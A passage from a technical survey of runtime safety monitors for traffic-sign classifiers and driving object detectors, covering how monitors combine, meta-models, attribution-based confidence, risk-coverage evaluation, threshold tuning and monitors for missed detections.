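Some of this correlation comes from errors that no monitor can detect. Suppose 15% of a classifier's errors are like the "60" that it confidently reads as "80", with typical features and a saliency map centred on the digits. A monitor that catches 80% of all errors must then catch 94% of the other 85%. Three such monitors, if they were independent on those detectable errors, would together miss just over 15% of all errors, and adding a fourth would change almost nothing. An informed attacker deliberately creates such errors by searching for perturbations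 that every monitor misses.

A combination also has to catch more errors than lowering one monitor's threshold would at the same false-alarm rate. In Weiss and Tonella's traffic-sign tests, softmax confidence caught about half the errors with 1% false alarms and almost nine in ten with 10%. Three independent monitors that each performed as well as softmax confidence did at the 1% setting would together catch 87.5% of errors with 3% false alarms, a large improvement. Measured gains have been much smaller. Shin and Kim gained very little from adding a distance score to confidence, and *ShiftGuard* gained nothing. Neither result concerns attacks, where a second signal is more useful.

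### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured how monitors combine for a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. They used three monitors:

- The monitor of operating conditions checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within a standard landing cone.
- The monitor of unfamiliar inputs computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
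- The monitor of model behaviour encloses the logits of correct training detections in a set of boxes, and raises an alarm if a new detection's logits fall outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training, and the network erred on 20.2% of the images. The table converts the published figures into shares of the errors and of the images the network got right. Its last row shows what three independent monitors with the same individual rates would achieve.

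| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarm rate | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Any of the three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |
| Any of the three, if independent | 51% | 40% | 17.3% |

The monitors' alarms overlap about as little as independence predicts, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary. But random alarms would overlap just as little. A monitor that rejected a random fifth of all images would catch about a fifth of the errors, mostly different ones from those the other monitors caught, yet it would be worthless because it would reject the same share of correctly classified images. The monitors of operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs did little better on these images, since they rejected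 misclassified and correctly classified images at nearly the same rate.

Adding those two to the behaviour monitor more than doubled the share of errors caught. But the error rate among accepted images fell only from 18.1% to 17.7%, and the share of all images rejected rose from 11% to 41%. Dario and colleagues used simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and they acknowledge that the system rejects too many images for safety-critical use.

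Khokhar's thesis on systems that can reject their own outputs recommends choosing components partly by "double fault", a measure of how often two components fail together. The runway results show why this measure is not enough for choosing monitors. A new monitor is worth adding only if it can tell errors from correct labels among the images that the existing monitors accept.

### Learning how to combine the scores

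An any-alarm rule ignores how far each score is from its threshold, while a meta-model uses the scores themselves and learns from examples how much weight to give each one. Hacker and Seewig, at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, used a meta-model to combine all three signals for traffic-sign classification.

In the design that Schotschneider and colleagues describe, a robustness monitor checks for adversarial perturbations, an uncertainty monitor for low confidence, and an interpretability monitor for unusual saliency maps. The monitors run beside a five-layer sign classifier, while a YOLOv2 object detector locates the signs. The meta-model uses the monitors' outputs to predict whether a triggering condition, as defined in ISO 21448, is present. Hacker and Seewig tested the system on GTSRB, on its companion GTSDB, which contains whole road scenes, and on 3D driving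 scenes they generated themselves.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), another survey, explains the saliency monitor. The monitor uses occlusion sensitivity, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. These changes form a saliency map, and the monitor computes the Euclidean distance between it and a stored map for the sign's class. Occlusion needs no gradients, but it needs many forward passes. Covering a 48-by-48-pixel sign with an 8-by-8-pixel square, moved 8 pixels at a time, takes 36 extra passes. The monitor could still miss the misread "60", and the meta-model would then have to rely on the other two scores.

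Hacker and Seewig report that their method handles all three types of error and performs better than existing monitors. Neither survey gives detection rates, false alarm rates or the type of meta-model, so it is unclear from them how large the improvement was, or whether the best single monitor could have matched it at the same false alarm rate.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest meta-models. It estimates the probability of an error from the scores s_1, s_2 and s_3 as

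P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3))),

where training chooses the constant b and the weights w. The table applies it to three invented signs, with scores from 0 to 1 for low confidence, perturbation and unusual saliency. The any-alarm rule uses a threshold of 0.5 for each score. Both meta-models have b = −4. Model A, trained on ordinary mistakes and attacks, has weights of 4, 4 and 4. Model B, trained on ordinary mistakes only, has weights of 5, 0 and 6.

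| Sign | Scores | Any-alarm rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, wrong label | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | accept | 69% | 60% |
| In low sun, correct label | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | reject | 23% | 33% |
| Attacked, wrong label | 0.02, 0.90, 0.40 | reject | 78% | 18% |

At a 50% cut-off, both meta-models do better than the any-alarm rule on the first two signs. They reject the blurred sign because three moderate scores together suggest an error, and they accept the sign in low sun because only one score is high.

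Meta-models have a longer history in driving. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, combined several measures of uncertainty for networks that label every pixel of a scene. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) introduced SPROUT, a more general system that computes many measures of uncertainty from a classifier's inputs and outputs and combines them to decide whether to block each label. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, tested SPROUT on 35 datasets of images and tables with more than 20 classifiers. SPROUT consistently rejected a significant share of the wrong labels, and sometimes all of them, though such figures are hard to judge without the false alarm rate.

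### Error types missing from the training data

Model B accepts the attacked sign because its training did not teach it to use the perturbation score. On ordinary mistakes, that score may add little information beyond the confidence score, so a weight near zero fits the training data well. The attack also raises confidence, which Model B has learned to treat as evidence that the classification is correct. A test on ordinary mistakes would not reveal the problem, since Model B might do as well there as Model A. The any-alarm rule catches the attack because a high perturbation score triggers it regardless of the other scores.

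The runway study suggests how this could happen with real monitors. Its monitor of unfamiliar inputs was nearly useless on the original test images, so a meta-model trained on similar images would probably have given it almost no weight and relied mainly on the behaviour monitor. Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The behaviour monitor caught only 6% of these errors but rejected 46% of the correct images, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

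A likely reason is that the behaviour monitor checks only the runways that the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway. Other corruptions did less damage. In the heaviest fog, the behaviour monitor caught 27% of errors and rejected 13% of correct images, so it was still somewhat informative. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs rejected every image under the strongest noise. That may be acceptable when the network is wrong on four images in five, but the monitor also rejected almost every image under the mildest noise, when the network was still right on 68%.

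Khokhar and colleagues write that developers have tested most uncertainty measures only on data like the training data, so nobody can tell whether the measures tend towards overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. They consider this an open problem with "suggestions but no best practices yet".

A combination learned on one type of error can sometimes work on another. For example, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector was fitted to FGSM attacks but also detected other small digital changes to the image. This is weaker evidence that a combination would catch errors caused by a sticker or a missing sign type. A developer can test this by leaving one type of error out of the meta-model's training and measuring how many errors of that type it still catches.

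The monitor can also be adapted with a few labels from the new conditions. Shao and colleagues trained a monitor that takes a traffic-sign network's 43 class probabilities as input, then adjusted it with labels for 1% of the images in each new test set. The adjusted monitor estimated the network's accuracy on those sets much better than the alternatives they tried. For a set of 30,000 images, a manufacturer would need 300 labels, which it could collect for a new country or camera but not for an undiscovered attack.

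### Perturbing the pixels that a saliency map highlights

Attribution-based confidence avoids this dependence on labelled errors. It combines two of the signals into a single score. A saliency map determines which pixels to alter, and the score measures how often the predicted label stays the same. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* to use only the trained network, without training data, a second model or calibration.

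The method starts with integrated gradients, which give each colour value x_j an attribution A_j for the predicted class. With a black baseline, dividing A_j by x_j recovers the average gradient, which approximates how sensitive the logit is to that value. The method turns these sensitivities into probabilities:

P_j = |A_j / x_j| / (|A_1 / x_1| + |A_2 / x_2| + … + |A_n / x_n|).

Suppose an image has three values, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, with attributions of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. The ratios of attribution to value are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 67%, 17% and 17%. The method uses these probabilities to choose which values to set to black in each of many copies, then runs the network on each copy. If 62 of 100 copies keep the original label, the confidence is 0.62.

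Choosing pixels this way saves effort, because a large image has too many possible changes to test at random and most would not affect the label. As described, though, the procedure changes only about one value per copy, because the probabilities add up to 1, and such a small change would rarely alter the label of a large photograph. The paper's examples mask the top 0.2% or 4% of the attributions, so the software presumably changes more values.

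The approach should work best against attacks that concentrate the evidence for the wrong class in a few pixels. In one example, a patch made the network label a yawl, a type of sailing boat, as a banana. Masking the pixels with the highest attributions often restored the correct label, while the original photograph kept its label when masked the same way. A project poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed the labels of nearly 80% of images with adversarial patches.

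Jha and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images on a network trained on MNIST's digits. Rejecting every image with a confidence of 0.85 or lower would remove 81% of the pictures of clothing and 74% of the pictures of letters, but also 30% of the ordinary digits, nearly all of which a good digit classifier labels correctly. Confidence was also low on most ImageNet images under FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and on most images under two kinds of patch attack.

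The paper reports these results as distributions of confidence and gives no AUROC for detecting errors. The NeurIPS reviewers criticised this in their published reviews (2019). One was not convinced that the method did better than ordinary confidence after calibration, and suggested combining the two. Another warned that an attacker who took the saliency map into account could produce adversarial images with high scores. Jha and colleagues argue, correctly, that fooling a network and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the network alone, but many detectors have failed against attackers who targeted both the network and the detector.

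The black baseline is a particular weakness for traffic signs. One reviewer pointed out that integrated gradients cannot highlight a black pixel, because such a pixel already equals the baseline. The digits on German speed-limit signs are black, and they are what a classifier most often misreads on these signs. The method could test them only indirectly, by blackening the white areas around them. A different baseline, or an average over several, would reduce the problem. Jha and colleagues did not test traffic signs.

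The method is also slow. With 50 steps for the integrated gradients and 100 altered copies, the network would have to run forwards 150 times and backwards 50 times for each sign.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes attribution-based confidence as a possible monitor for a safety-critical system, but adds that the system would probably also need a separate guard that checks the environment. This fits the method's design, because a network can give a stable label to an image from conditions it was not built for.

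The more recent *DiL* (Giloni, 2025) also uses saliency maps to score how uncertain a network is about the objects it has found or missed in a scene. The score is meant to cover any kind of abnormality, and the nine test cases included partly hidden objects, unfamiliar objects, and digital and physical adversarial patches.

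## How should monitors be compared, and where should the alarm threshold be set?

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise a dozen false alarms for every error it catches, because a good classifier makes few errors. A fair comparison therefore needs a realistic error rate, every kind of error the classifier may make on the road, and an estimate of how much harm a false alarm does. The best threshold also depends on these factors, and a threshold tuned on one kind of error often works worse on another.

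### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 10,000 sign images, about the error rate of IDSIA's committee on GTSRB, and a monitor catches 80% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate. The monitor catches 40 errors but also rejects about 498 of the 9,950 correct labels, so only 40 of its 538 alarms, or 7.4%, flag actual errors. Of the 9,462 labels it accepts, 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%.

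If the scores of errors and correct labels follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.96. This high value doesn't reflect how rare errors are, because the AUROC compares one error with one correct output at a time. On Shao and colleagues' half-adversarial test set, where 57% of labels were wrong, more than 95% of the monitor's alarms would flag real errors.

The next table uses the same bell curves to show what other thresholds would do on the 10,000 signs.

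| False alarm rate | Errors caught | Alarms | Real alarms | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 of 50 | 24 | 58% | 99.8% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 28 of 50 | 128 | 22% | 98.7% | 0.22% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 538 | 7.4% | 94.6% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 47.5 of 50 | 2,038 | 2.3% | 79.6% | 0.03% |

Each additional error caught brings more false alarms than the last. Moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting adds about 34 false alarms for each extra error caught, and moving from 5% to 20% adds about 200 per extra error. The 5% setting is the best of the four if a missed error does as much harm as 50 false alarms, but the 1% setting is better if a missed error does as much harm as only 20 false alarms.

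Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, because an unused monitor catches no errors.

### The risk-coverage curve

The last two columns of the table are points on a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the outputs from least to most suspicious, accepts them one at a time and recalculates the error rate after each.

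In the set of ten invented images from the first section, the three least suspicious labels are correct, so the risk is 0% at 30% coverage. The fourth image, the stop sign with adversarial stickers, is misclassified and raises the risk to 25%. Two correct labels then lower it to 17% at 60% coverage, and at full coverage it reaches 40%, the classifier's overall error rate. The curve shows that this monitor cannot keep the error rate below 10% while accepting more than three of the ten images.

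*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the area under this curve as the main measure of a monitor because, unlike the AUROC, it takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Some monitors require changes to the classifier's training, and a change that adds easily detected errors can raise the AUROC while making the whole system worse. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability of the correct class, had a better AUROC in its developers' tests than averaged softmax confidence from Monte Carlo dropout. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and when the 2022 paper's tests took this into account, dropout did better on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

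Two years later, a team that included Jaeger showed that the recommended area measure gives far too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In the ten-image set, the average risk over the ten steps is 0.19. If the stickered sign had the lowest suspicion score instead of the fourth lowest, the average would nearly double to 0.37, mainly because the first image the monitor accepted would be an error, so the risk would start at 100%.

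Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by all images, including rejected ones. Averaged over all thresholds, this gives

(1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is the classifier's accuracy. For the ten images the result is 0.12, and it rises only to 0.15 if the stickered sign moves to first place. When Traub and colleagues switched to this measure, the three best of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, they traced one misleading comparison to a handful of high-confidence "errors" in which the picture was ambiguous or the dataset's own label was wrong.

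The formula also shows that a system with a higher AUROC can be worse overall. In the sign example, the classifier is 99.5% accurate and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.96, so the average rate of undetected errors is 0.021%. With a 99% accurate classifier and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.98, the rate is 0.025%. The second monitor ranks errors better, but it misses more of them on average because its classifier makes twice as many.

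An average over all thresholds is of limited use for a car because it includes settings at which the monitor rejects most signs. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging only over the relevant range when some levels of coverage are clearly unacceptable. The error rate at a fixed coverage, say 99%, would be simpler and easier to explain to a safety engineer.

### Testing on every source of error

Jaeger and colleagues also object that research on error detection has split into separate fields. One field tests monitors on ordinary mistakes and another on images from unknown classes, and researchers rarely compare methods across fields. Researchers in both say they aim to catch a classifier's failures in use, so Jaeger and colleagues argue that they should test each method on all realistic sources of error and compare it with methods from every field.

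They ran such a comparison on six image collections, none of them of traffic signs. The tests covered ordinary images, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes (such as a new breed of a known animal), and new classes. No published method beat softmax confidence across all of these tests. The table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance, using two versions of a vision transformer, each tuned for one of the scores. It reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted images, so lower is better.

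| Training images | Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 0.98% | 1.60% |
| Objects in broad categories | Unfamiliar varieties | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| House-number digits | Includes digits missing from training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| House-number digits | Includes CIFAR-10 pictures | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was better only when new classes appeared, and not on every collection. Researchers who tested only new classes could easily have concluded that it was the better monitor.

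However, the comparison included no adversarial attacks, which cause the errors that confidence is worst at detecting. In Gasimov's 2026 tests, perturbation detectors did far better than confidence on the same traffic-sign classifiers. But Gasimov tested whether the detectors flagged attacked images, including those the classifier got right, and did not measure how well they found ordinary mistakes, which would have hurt their results.

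When all errors are pooled into one score, the ranking of monitors depends on the mix of causes. Suppose confidence has an AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary mistakes and 0.10 on attacks, and a perturbation detector has 0.60 and 0.95. If attacks cause 10% of the errors, confidence has the higher pooled AUROC, 0.82 to 0.64, but if they cause half, the detector does, 0.78 to 0.50. Nobody knows what share of errors on real roads will come from attacks, so a test should report results for each cause as well as the total.

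Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can also make confidence scores worse at detecting errors, which could affect monitors in cars. When a computer stores numbers with limited precision, a softmax confidence very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, so errors and correct labels get the same score. For their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.95 with 64-bit numbers to 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. Engineers often use low precision to make networks run faster on small computers, so they should check for rounding before they blame the confidence score. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax fixes the problem, and dividing them by a temperature before softmax reduces it.

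### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Risk-coverage curves treat every error as equally bad and every rejection as harmless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that relax both assumptions. An engineer first decides how to score the safety of what follows from each output, and how to score the system's progress with its task. The measures are averages over the test images:

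- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with a perfect classifier minus the score with the actual classifier and monitor.
- Availability cost is the progress score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest scoring, an undetected error gets a safety score of 0, a rejected correct label gets a progress score of 0, and everything else gets 1. For the 10,000 signs, the safety gain is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and the residual hazard is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, which add up to the classifier's error rate of 0.5%. The availability cost is 498/10,000, or 5.0%. The monitor therefore rejects about 12 correct labels for every error it catches, which is not obvious from its 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate.

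Weighting errors by severity can change how well a monitor scores. Guerin and colleagues note that reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30" is worse than reading a 30 sign as "speed limit 20". Suppose 5 of the 50 errors are dangerous and count fully, while the other 45 count a tenth as much, giving a total hazard of 9.5 units. The monitor, which catches 40 of the errors, removes 89% of the hazard if the ten it misses are all mild, but only 42% if they include the five dangerous ones.

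Their own experiments show how much the scoring matters. They ran 53 driving simulations with smoke, rain, sun flare and other disturbances, in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car with an emergency braking system. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were consistent between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. They scored the same monitor in two ways.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
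|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions avoided and driving time lost | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss. By the second, it prevented half of the collisions but cut driving time by 80 percentage points, because a single false alarm ended the drive. Each simulation had 220 frames, so even a false alarm rate of 1% per frame would stop 89% of the drives if false alarms were independent across frames. A real car could resume after a false alarm and so would lose less driving time, but the false alarm rate per image is still a poor guide to how often a car would stop.

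False alarms can also reduce safety. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that screens emergency landing sites for a drone. Its safety gain was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe sites it rejected, but only 0.108 when measured by where the drone came down, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other. Similarly, a false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway can reduce safety.

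A positive safety gain is not enough to justify a monitor, since rejecting images at random also produces one. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with many errors, a monitor based on the classifier's features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it caught 23% of errors and rejected 23% of correct labels, which is what rejecting 23% of images at random would be expected to achieve. Guerin and colleagues don't point this out. Reports of the three measures should include the result for a random monitor with the same number of alarms.

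### Which published results held up?

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) tried to repeat published results for three monitors that read a network's internal values or weights. None of them uses saliency maps or softmax confidence. SelfChecker finds the class that each layer's values most resemble and raises an alarm if most of these classes differ from the final label. DeepInfer works backwards from the network's weights to derive conditions that a trustworthy input should meet. Prophecy uses internal values to learn rules that separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

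The researchers replicated SelfChecker's main result. On CIFAR-10, it caught 64% of errors with a 3% false alarm rate, close to the published figures. DeepInfer was originally tested on tabular data, such as bank records, and the researchers reproduced its results on only two of the four datasets. They had to modify the code before SelfChecker worked on tables or DeepInfer worked on images. Prophecy, which was new to this task, at first caught only 5% of errors on CIFAR-10. After the researchers balanced its training data between correct and wrong outputs, it caught 74%, with an 18% false alarm rate.

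The study's own counts contradict its conclusion that DeepInfer generally performed best. The CIFAR-10 classifier made 1,955 errors on the test images, but the study reports that DeepInfer caught 3,938. The totals match the classifier's accuracy only if the columns for real and false alarms were swapped. With the columns corrected, DeepInfer caught 76% of errors but rejected 49% of correct labels, which is far worse than SelfChecker. The counts for the tabular data show the same reversal. The study rightly criticizes published monitors for defining "true positive" inconsistently, but it seems to have made the same mistake.

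The study also left out softmax confidence, citing earlier work that found it unreliable. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the results of Jaeger and colleagues, and without softmax confidence as a baseline, the study cannot show whether any of the three methods is worth its computing time. SelfChecker took about 1,350 seconds to check CIFAR-10 images on a 48-core server. If that covered the 10,000 test images, it needed about 0.14 seconds per image, which is too slow for a camera running at ten frames a second.

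### Do thresholds tuned on known threats work on unknown ones?

The AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold, and a good threshold may be hard to find before the errors occur. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They used two networks on each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with four monitors: softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance, and a method that encloses normal features in boxes. This let them test confidence scores and a perturbation detector on the same classifiers, and they evaluated all four monitors against the classifiers' actual errors.

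Each of these 24 combinations faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were unknown classes, three were changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were the attacks FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
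- ordinary images and examples of all nine

They also tried two tuning targets. The first was F1, which balances the detection rate against the share of alarms that are real. For F1, they had to even out the numbers of errors and correct labels, because otherwise 116 of 864 thresholds rejected every image. The second was the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct labels accepted. The experiment produced 1,728 outcomes in all.

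Thresholds tuned on the actual threat ranked best, and examples of other threats did not make up for its absence. When each tuning set was used with its better target, thresholds tuned on ordinary images alone scored higher on the geometric mean than those tuned with the other eight threats, and did equally well on F1. Adding the actual threat to a tuning set that already contained the other eight made no significant difference, apparently because they outweighed it.

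The study mainly reports rankings, so the typical size of these effects is unclear. The table below shows one example, in which Mahalanobis distance is used to catch errors on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. The researchers chose this example partly because it shows large differences. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Images used for tuning | Tuned for F1 | Tuned for geometric mean |
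|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 97% / 45% | 91% / 32% |
| Ordinary and FGSM | 91% / 32% | 88% / 29% |
| Ordinary and eight other threats | 94% / 35% | 61% / 16% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every cell because only the threshold changes. The eight other threats range from images that look strange but get correct labels to attacks that look normal but cause errors. This range spreads out both groups of scores and moves the threshold away from where it should be for FGSM.

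All six thresholds would be unusable on ordinary roads, where errors are much rarer than in this example, in which about a quarter of the test images were errors. On the 10,000 signs with 50 errors, even the threshold tuned on FGSM for the geometric mean would raise about 2,900 alarms, of which 44 would be real. The geometric mean does not account for how rare errors are, and neither does F1 when it is computed on equal numbers of errors and correct classifications. In the table of thresholds at the start of this section, the 5% and 20% settings have the same geometric mean, 0.87, although the second adds about 1,500 false alarms to catch seven or eight more errors. The thresholds do not carry over to cars, though the ranking of the tuning sets may well do so.

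In a related test, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tuned detectors on images of unknown classes, then tested them on other changes, including adversarial attacks and computer-generated pictures. It describes these two as among the hardest cases for detectors added to an already trained network. The results show that a detector's settings other than the threshold also have to cope with threats missing from the tuning data. The tests did not evaluate any particular threshold, because they measured AUROC, which is computed across all thresholds.

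### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer may want to promise that no more than a certain share of accepted labels will be wrong. The developer can use labelled images not used in training to calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold, then pick the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit below the target.

*ShiftGuard* did this for its CIFAR-10 classifier, with a target of 5%. When 1,000 labelled images were available, a threshold on entropy accepted 85% of the test images, and 2.1% of the accepted labels were wrong. Adding the distance score lowered the share accepted to 81%. With only 250 labelled images, the combined score could not meet the target at any threshold. Because the study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, it had to allow for one of them looking good by luck. So even 250 accepted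 images with no errors would prove only that the error rate was below 3.4%.

Traffic signs need much stricter limits and therefore much more data. In the sign example, 10 of 9,462 accepted labels were wrong, or 0.11%. If a single threshold was chosen in advance, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.18%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 accepted images with no errors. These calculations also assume that the images are independent, but pictures of the same sign are not, as with the overexposed sign that misled IDSIA's committee, so the real uncertainty is larger.

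The guarantee also fails when conditions change. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 so that at most 15% of accepted labels would be wrong. The limit held almost exactly on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones. An attacker could break it too, because attacked images don't come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold.

Vardal and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one to handle changing conditions. They took a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate and added haze and blur to the test set at five levels each, which gave 25 versions. If the classifier's accuracy on a version was at least 70%, they marked the images in that version as safe for normal driving. Between 40% and 70%, the car should limit its speed, which gives it more time to read each sign. Below 40%, it should stop or hand over to a person.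 A second network learned to predict from a single image which of the three categories it belonged to, and was right 92% of the time.

Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, so a monitor with graded responses can react earlier. But this monitor checks the conditions, not the label, so it would raise no alarm if the classifier misread a clear "60" as "80". Its 70% limit also allows normal driving when three labels in ten are wrong. The 92% figure is probably too high, because the images were shuffled before they were split into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both.

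## Do these signals work for object detectors and in cars on the road?

An object detector must find the pedestrians, vehicles and signs in a scene as well as label them, so it can fail by missing one. Confidence scores and saliency maps give limited help with this error because they mostly describe objects the network has found. Several monitors from 2026 check the detector's internal values for signs of a miss. They usually perform better than confidence scores, though sometimes only slightly, and those tested on driving data still raise many false alarms. A US investigation of Tesla concerns the related problem of whether cars on public roads detect when their cameras' visibility is degraded and warn the driver in time.

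### A missed object leaves nothing to score

A detector scores a large number of candidate boxes, drops those below a cut-off, and outputs the rest, each with a class and a confidence score. Suppose a street contains three parked cars and a pedestrian, and the detector returns three boxes labelled "car" with scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. All three labels are right, so a monitor that checks each box should accept them all. The pedestrian has no box, so the monitor has no score to check. The detector may have dropped a candidate box around the pedestrian because it scored only 0.3. A lower cut-off would then keep that box, along with boxes around things that aren't pedestrians. But sometimes no candidate box fits the pedestrian, and lowering the cut-off doesn't help.

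Saliency maps have the same gap. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a particular score, and a missed pedestrian provides no such score. Maps that don't depend on the class, such as VisualBackProp's, still cover the whole image, but low values on the pavement could mean either that the network overlooked somebody or that the pavement is empty. Perturbation detectors that compare outputs before and after a transformation are less affected. A pedestrian's box that appears only after mild compression is a reason to suspect an error, but the comparison gives no warning if the detector misses the pedestrian in both versions.

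Monitors for missed objects therefore usually estimate whether the detector has missed anything in the whole frame. To train and test them, researchers need a rule for what counts as a miss. A common rule counts an object as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box is at least 0.5 of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The ratio is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6, so the pedestrian counts as found. If the box is 15 pixels to the right, the ratio is 2,500/5,500, or 0.45, and the pedestrian counts as missed, although the car would presumably still brake.

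Judging whole frames also means that any score that rises with the number of objects will predict misses to some extent, even if it contains no other information about the detector. If a detector misses 2% of objects, independently of one another, it misses at least one object in 10% of frames with five objects and in 45% of frames with thirty.

### Reading the detector's internal values

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in LiDAR scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses). It uses data from NuScenes, a collection of 20-second drives with two labelled frames a second. A frame counts as an error if CenterPoint misses at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. CenterPoint misses a road user if it places no box of the right class within 3 metres of that road user's centre.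 It made an error in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

TRIM leaves the detector unchanged and summarises each feature map from its early and middle layers by the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 feature maps, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers for four consecutive frames and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object. Yatbaz and colleagues hoped a sequence of frames would reveal problems that build up gradually, such as a parked van hiding more and more of a cyclist. The summaries discard position, so TRIM cannot locate the missed object.

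Using a sequence of frames instead of a single frame raised TRIM's AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. Yatbaz and colleagues also tested simple confidence, taking the highest score in each frame and treating a low value as suspicious. This did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436, and averaging over four frames lowered it to 0.423. They suggest this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a very high score. In the street example, the highest score is 0.95 whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian.

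But the highest score in a frame summarizes confidence poorly, and a monitor can learn more from the full set of scores. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, included such a monitor as a baseline, a classifier trained on an object detector's confidence scores. They ran two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, on camera images from KITTI, which has 7,481 urban driving images, and BDD100K, which is much larger and has more varied weather and lighting. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any vehicle or person.

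The paper's own monitor, LFA, takes feature maps from four layers of the detector and averages each map over all positions. It converts the four lists of averages to the same length and passes them through an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each layer of the detector. The table compares LFA with the confidence baseline and with a monitor that uses only the last of the four layers. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of frames with missed objects that the monitor failed to flag.

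| Data and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer only | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 / 18% | 0.891 / 6% | 0.912 / 21% |
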